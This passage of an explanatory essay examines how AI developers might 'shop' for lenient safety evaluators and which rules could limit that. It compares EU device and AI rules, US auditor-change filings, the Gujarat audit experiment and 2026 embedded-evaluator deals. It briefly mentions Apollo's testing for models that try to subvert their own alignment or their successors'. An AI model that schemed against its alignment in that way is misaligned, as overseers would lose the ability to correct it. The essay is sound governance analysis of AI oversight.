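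A government can also choose a favourable evaluator. Officials who want a domestic company to succeed might prefer an agency they control, especially one that no longer publishes its research. The reported request does not show that the White House had this aim, but a developer's good faith would not protect the public from a government that did.

### What limits shopping

Avoiding a respected evaluator could damage a developer's reputation, but only if outsiders notice. The Mythos 5.1 decision is some evidence of this risk, since the Financial Times and several other outlets reported it within ten days. They could notice only because AISI normally tests major models. Nobody would notice if a developer didn't use a small auditor that had never tested its models before, or quietly agreed with an evaluator to leave one topic out.

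A developer may also be discouraged from shopping for a favourable evaluator because it will need evaluators for its next model. If it drops a critical one, others may demand better terms. Anthropic and AISI kept working together through their dispute, and discussed their findings on the July incident before publishing them in October.

But repeated dealings also mean that the evaluator could lose future business or cooperation. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings it regular or large business. They cite a study that found repeat issuers were more likely to stay with an agency that had rated them favourably early on. METR works mostly in partnership with developers and would have much less to report if they stopped cooperating. It has publicly criticised Anthropic, which suggests that this dependence has not silenced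 it.

The small number of evaluators limits shopping more directly. If only two bodies can test a model for a particular danger, the chance that at least one will wrongly clear it is 36%, compared with 67% for five. A missing evaluator is also easier to notice when there are few. Still, the credit rating industry had only three large agencies, and in 2008 Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". Even with only one evaluator, a developer can seek a favourable result by narrowing the scope of the test.

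This limit will weaken if the field grows. More evaluators would bring more expertise and more chances to catch a danger, but they would also give developers more verdicts to choose from. The audit and rating studies suggest that competition among evaluators could make the problem worse unless the public can see who tested a model and what they found.

### What would prove it

Proving that a developer shopped for a favourable evaluator requires showing that it knew of an unfavourable verdict or had good reason to expect one, that it then changed who tested, what they tested or what they published, and that the verdict was the reason for the change. Dates and public statements can establish the first two, but the reason is much harder to prove. An internal message or staff testimony might prove it, as might a pattern across many releases that nothing else explains.

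| Case | Did the developer know of bad news? | What changed? | Is there proof of motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and Mythos 5.1 | Yes, about Mythos 5 | AISI could not test before release | No, and government policy is a plausible cause |
| AISI and the models of 22 September | Yes, about earlier models | The companies reportedly had to wait for US review | No, and the request is a sufficient explanation |
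| Apollo and Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Apollo did not retest the final version | No, and Anthropic published Apollo's advice |
| METR and the speed of Anthropic's research | Unclear | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence | No, and Anthropic cited competition |

None of these cases meets the standard, and no other public case appears to. That is only weak evidence that shopping for evaluators is rare, because a developer that did it successfully would leave little for outsiders to find. Even a list of published evaluations is incomplete. For example, METR lists no separate report on Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic's system card describes METR's findings.

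A statistical test like Lennox's is not yet possible for AI. It would need a record of every evaluator that developers used or declined to use, and enough verdicts to predict what the evaluators they declined would have found. Lennox studied 828 American dismissals, but only a handful of AI cases are known, and government policy may have caused the most prominent ones.

If AISI published another serious finding about one developer while no government request was in force, and only that developer then stopped giving AISI its models, that single case would make shopping much harder to rule out than it was in September 2026.

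## Rules that limit the choice of evaluator

A developer can seek a favorable verdict by choosing a lenient evaluator, replacing a critical one, narrowing the test or withholding a report. Companies that make medical devices, publish accounts or run polluting factories face similar temptations, so regulators have taken some of these choices away from them. AI developers still make most of these choices, although the agreements and commitments of late 2026 have begun to limit them.

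### Hidden attempts

A company that wants to sell a higher-risk medical device in the European Union usually needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess such products. Article 53 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation allows the manufacturer to choose the notified body but makes it hard to try several in secret. The manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment. If it withdraws an application before the decision, the notified body must tell the other notified bodies. When the manufacturer applies elsewhere, it must declare the withdrawal and give details of any earlier refusal. Notified bodies must also record refused certificates in a public database.

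Covering withdrawals is important because a manufacturer may learn well before the decision that an assessment is going badly. If the rule covered only refusals, the manufacturer could avoid it by withdrawing in time.

Suppose, as before, that independent evaluators each flag 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and that 5% of models are unsafe. If the first evaluator to test a model clears it, the chance that it is unsafe falls to 1.2%. If another evaluator had already flagged the model in a hidden attempt, the chance after the same clearance is about 9%, so a reader who doesn't know about the flag will underestimate the risk by a factor of seven.

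Article 53 does not stop a manufacturer from applying first to the body it expects to be most lenient. It also does not cover informal conversations before an application.

Annex VII of the EU AI Act has a similar but narrower rule. A company applying to a notified body must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another one. The declaration doesn't cover past refusals, though the Act separately requires notified bodies to tell each other about approvals they have refused or withdrawn. The Annex applies to certain high-risk systems, mainly biometric ones, and even for these, a company that follows the official technical standards can often assess itself instead. It doesn't cover frontier models as such, so Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to make this declaration when they release a new Claude or GPT model.

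A version for frontier AI would need a broader trigger than a formal application, because developers usually invite evaluators to test. At each release, the developer could list every outside body that had access to any checkpoint of the model, including those that stopped testing early, and what each was allowed to test. If the list omitted what each body was allowed to test, a developer could comply and still keep an evaluator away from the area where the developer expected problems.

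### Silent replacement

American listed companies must report a change of auditor to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, within four business days. In this public filing, the company must state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and whether either of the auditor's last two annual reports contained an adverse or qualified opinion. The company must also describe any disagreement in that period about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if they had not resolved it.

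The company must ask the outgoing auditor for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with the company's account, and must file that letter too. Another provision is meant to prevent opinion-shopping. If the company consulted the new auditor beforehand about how to treat a particular transaction, or about what opinion the auditor might give, it must disclose this if the advice was important to its decision.

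Companies shopped despite these rules, as Lennox found, so disclosure seems to be more useful for warning readers than for stopping companies.

A similar rule would still have helped in September 2026. Anthropic would have had to explain within days why AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1, and AISI could have publicly agreed or disagreed. Neither statement would have proved a motive, but outsiders would have had more evidence than the order of events.

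The rule would need adapting, because a listed company must always have an auditor, while AI evaluators mostly work under short agreements. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement for the nonprofit lab to spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December. The two intend to follow this with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but OpenAI could drop that plan without dismissing an evaluator. A rule for AI would therefore have to count it as a change of evaluator when a developer decides not to renew an agreement, or releases a model without using an evaluator who tested the previous one.

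### Selection and pay

With disclosure, a company can still choose and pay its examiner. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) report what happened in the Indian state of Gujarat when companies could do neither.

Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For two years, four economists worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half for a new system and left the rest under the old one.

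The new system made four changes:

- The experimenters assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory no longer paid them.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of factories and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

The repeat measurements showed that auditors under the old system typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but 59% actually did.

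Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Factory emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, mostly among the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so better incentives improved reporting without the need to replace dishonest auditors.

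The experiment is unusually strong evidence because factories got the new system at random. Its main limitation is that the changes were introduced together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fee or the repeat checks.

Each part has a rough equivalent in AI. Of the two evaluators described earlier, one clears 50% of unsafe models and the other clears 5%. If a public body chooses between them by coin toss, an unsafe model's best chance of clearance falls from 50% to 27.5%. That is a big improvement, but the lenient evaluator still clears half of the unsafe models it assesses.

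Repeat checks could do that, and they may be more useful in AI than in Gujarat. In the credit-rating model by Bolton and colleagues, an evaluator gains from leniency when a wrong verdict is unlikely to come to light. For a catastrophic AI risk, the chance of a wrong verdict coming to light might be one in a thousand. If the evaluator's private signal is again right 80% of the time, a benefit equal to 0.08% of the possible damage to its reputation is enough to make leniency worthwhile. If another team rechecks a quarter of all verdicts and reliably finds such errors, the benefit has to exceed about 20% of that damage.

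Paying evaluators from a central pool would change less, because METR and Transluce take no fees and depend on developers mainly for access. The closest equivalent to Gujarat's central pool would be guaranteed access to the developer's next model, even after a bad report.

### Publication

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave up some control over outside evaluators in autumn 2026, but on different terms. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR would get "employee-like access" and publish its own risk assessments. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company wants to narrow the gap between what it and evaluators know about its systems. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but gave them less access and more limited rights to publish.

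A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each to work within an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors.

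| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | A separate scope for each; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone not pre-approved |
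| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | For Transluce, intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Delay | METR published an assessment three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI can request delays |
| Veto | None | None over Transluce's whole report, but it may not publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. According to a Ukrainian account of the announcement (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

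Those categories sound narrower than any non-public information, which METR says Anthropic had the right to redact from the November assessment of its research speed. Either that assessment had different terms from those announced in October, or the categories are broader than the examples suggest.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks conversations with employees matter because evaluators learn from them what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors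 can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

In early December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and Nightingale researchers warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). If they did, a report that found no sign of subversion would be very weak evidence of safety. Readers would know to discount it only because Apollo negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work in public.

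OpenAI's agreement with Transluce includes two safeguards that other developers could copy. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, so if OpenAI narrows the test, the public will know. The full, unredacted findings will also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can hear appeals about access and redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the same group of organisations, so a government body would be more independent.

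The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development. Transluce will study at least one internal-only model, but if it finds such a problem there, OpenAI's board committee will learn of it and the public will not.

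Delaying a report is easier to defend than redacting or banning it, because a developer may need time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors already included time to fix findings before publication. But a delay past the launch keeps the report out of the debate about whether to release the model. A fixed limit on the delay would prevent this, with extensions only for details that would help an attacker.

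### Who selects the evaluator under current AI rules

AI companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

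Under those commitments, companies still choose their own auditors. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire auditors a month before standards are due for the controls those auditors may check.

It is also unclear how much outside work the Accord requires. OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's earlier promise. If OpenAI is right, a company can satisfy the Accord with a temporary project whose scope it sets and whose staff it approves.

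Companies can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter requires signatories to have the most capable models tested by qualified, independent external evaluators. A signatory is exempt if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search.

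The company still selects the evaluator, but it must explain its choice to the European Commission's AI Office, or justify using no outside evaluator. This is a useful check on replacing a critical evaluator, because an official can ask why last year's evaluator is missing. It does much less to reveal evaluators the company tried but didn't disclose, because the company can explain its choice without listing them. The explanation also isn't automatically made public.

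The second exception could be abused. A developer that offered very little access might find that no serious evaluator wanted the job, and then say truthfully that its search had failed. The Code still requires the developer to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office could make such abuse harder by asking to see the terms the developer had offered.

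After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model and publish criteria for assessing applications. Evaluators can then apply instead of waiting for an invitation, although the developer still decides who qualifies.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the information a company provides is insufficient or there are signs of a systemic risk. It can demand access for the experts and fine a company that refuses. This is the current AI rule closest to Gujarat's, because a public body chooses the examiner rather than the company. But the Commission uses the power case by case, so neither developers nor the public can count on an outside check of every model.

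| Rule | Who selects the evaluator | What the company must disclose about its choice |
|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices | The manufacturer | Withdrawn and refused applications |
| US company audits | The company, through its audit committee | A change of auditor and recent disagreements |
| Gujarat experiment | The experimenters, at random | Nothing, since it had no choice |
| White House Accord | The developer | No known requirement |
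| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Reasons for the choice, to the AI Office |
| AI Act investigation | The European Commission | Nothing, since it has no choice |

### What stricter rules would cost

Random assignment only works if several evaluators can do the same job. Gujarat's auditors all measured the same pollutants, while METR specialises in autonomy, Apollo in scheming and SecureBio in biology. If only two evaluators are qualified to test for a danger, a random draw gives the developer the one it prefers half the time. The same few organisations are also already stretched across companies. METR has six people at Anthropic and is one of the four assessors at OpenAI, and under the Accord six companies need auditors at the same time. A strict rule introduced too early might bring in evaluators that can write reports but lack the skill to elicit a model's full capabilities.

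Secrecy is also a concern, because a developer that must accept any evaluator a public body assigns has to trust that evaluator with unreleased models and research that rivals would like to see. OpenAI deals with this by screening Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But a developer could use such screening to keep out a critic, so it would be safer for a public body to vet evaluators in advance and keep a list of those it approves.

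Some rules take much more time to follow than others. A declaration about earlier evaluators takes an afternoon, and a notice that an evaluator has left need not delay a release. Repeating a test could add weeks. But Gujarat's repeat checks covered only a sample of factories, and much of their value came from auditors knowing that someone might check their work. AI evaluators could be rechecked in the same way after a release, if the developer had kept the checkpoint.

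A government could remove this choice by requiring every developer to use one official evaluator. Developers could no longer shop among evaluators, but everyone would have a reason to influence that one body. Official evaluators can also weaken quickly. By November 2026, the American testing centre had lost its permanent leadership and stopped publishing research. If the only evaluator came to clear half of all unsafe models, adding a second, independent evaluator that clears 20% of them, and giving each a veto, would cut the share that pass from 50% to 10%.

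Private evaluators can also grow too close to the companies they assess. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors.

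METR has some answers to Gyges's criticism. It is funded by donations, its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to disclosing any conflict it can't remove, and it has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once in 2026. Gyges's strongest point is about authority, because Anthropic can end the arrangement however well METR behaves. The remedy is a rule about access, because another evaluator working on the same terms would have the same problem.

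Governments could also have evaluators chosen by a public office that does no testing itself. The office would keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each model and pay for the work, while the developer could still hire a second. The office could still come under pressure to fill its list with lenient evaluators. Publishing how often repeat checks confirmed each evaluator's verdicts would make such leniency easier to detect.
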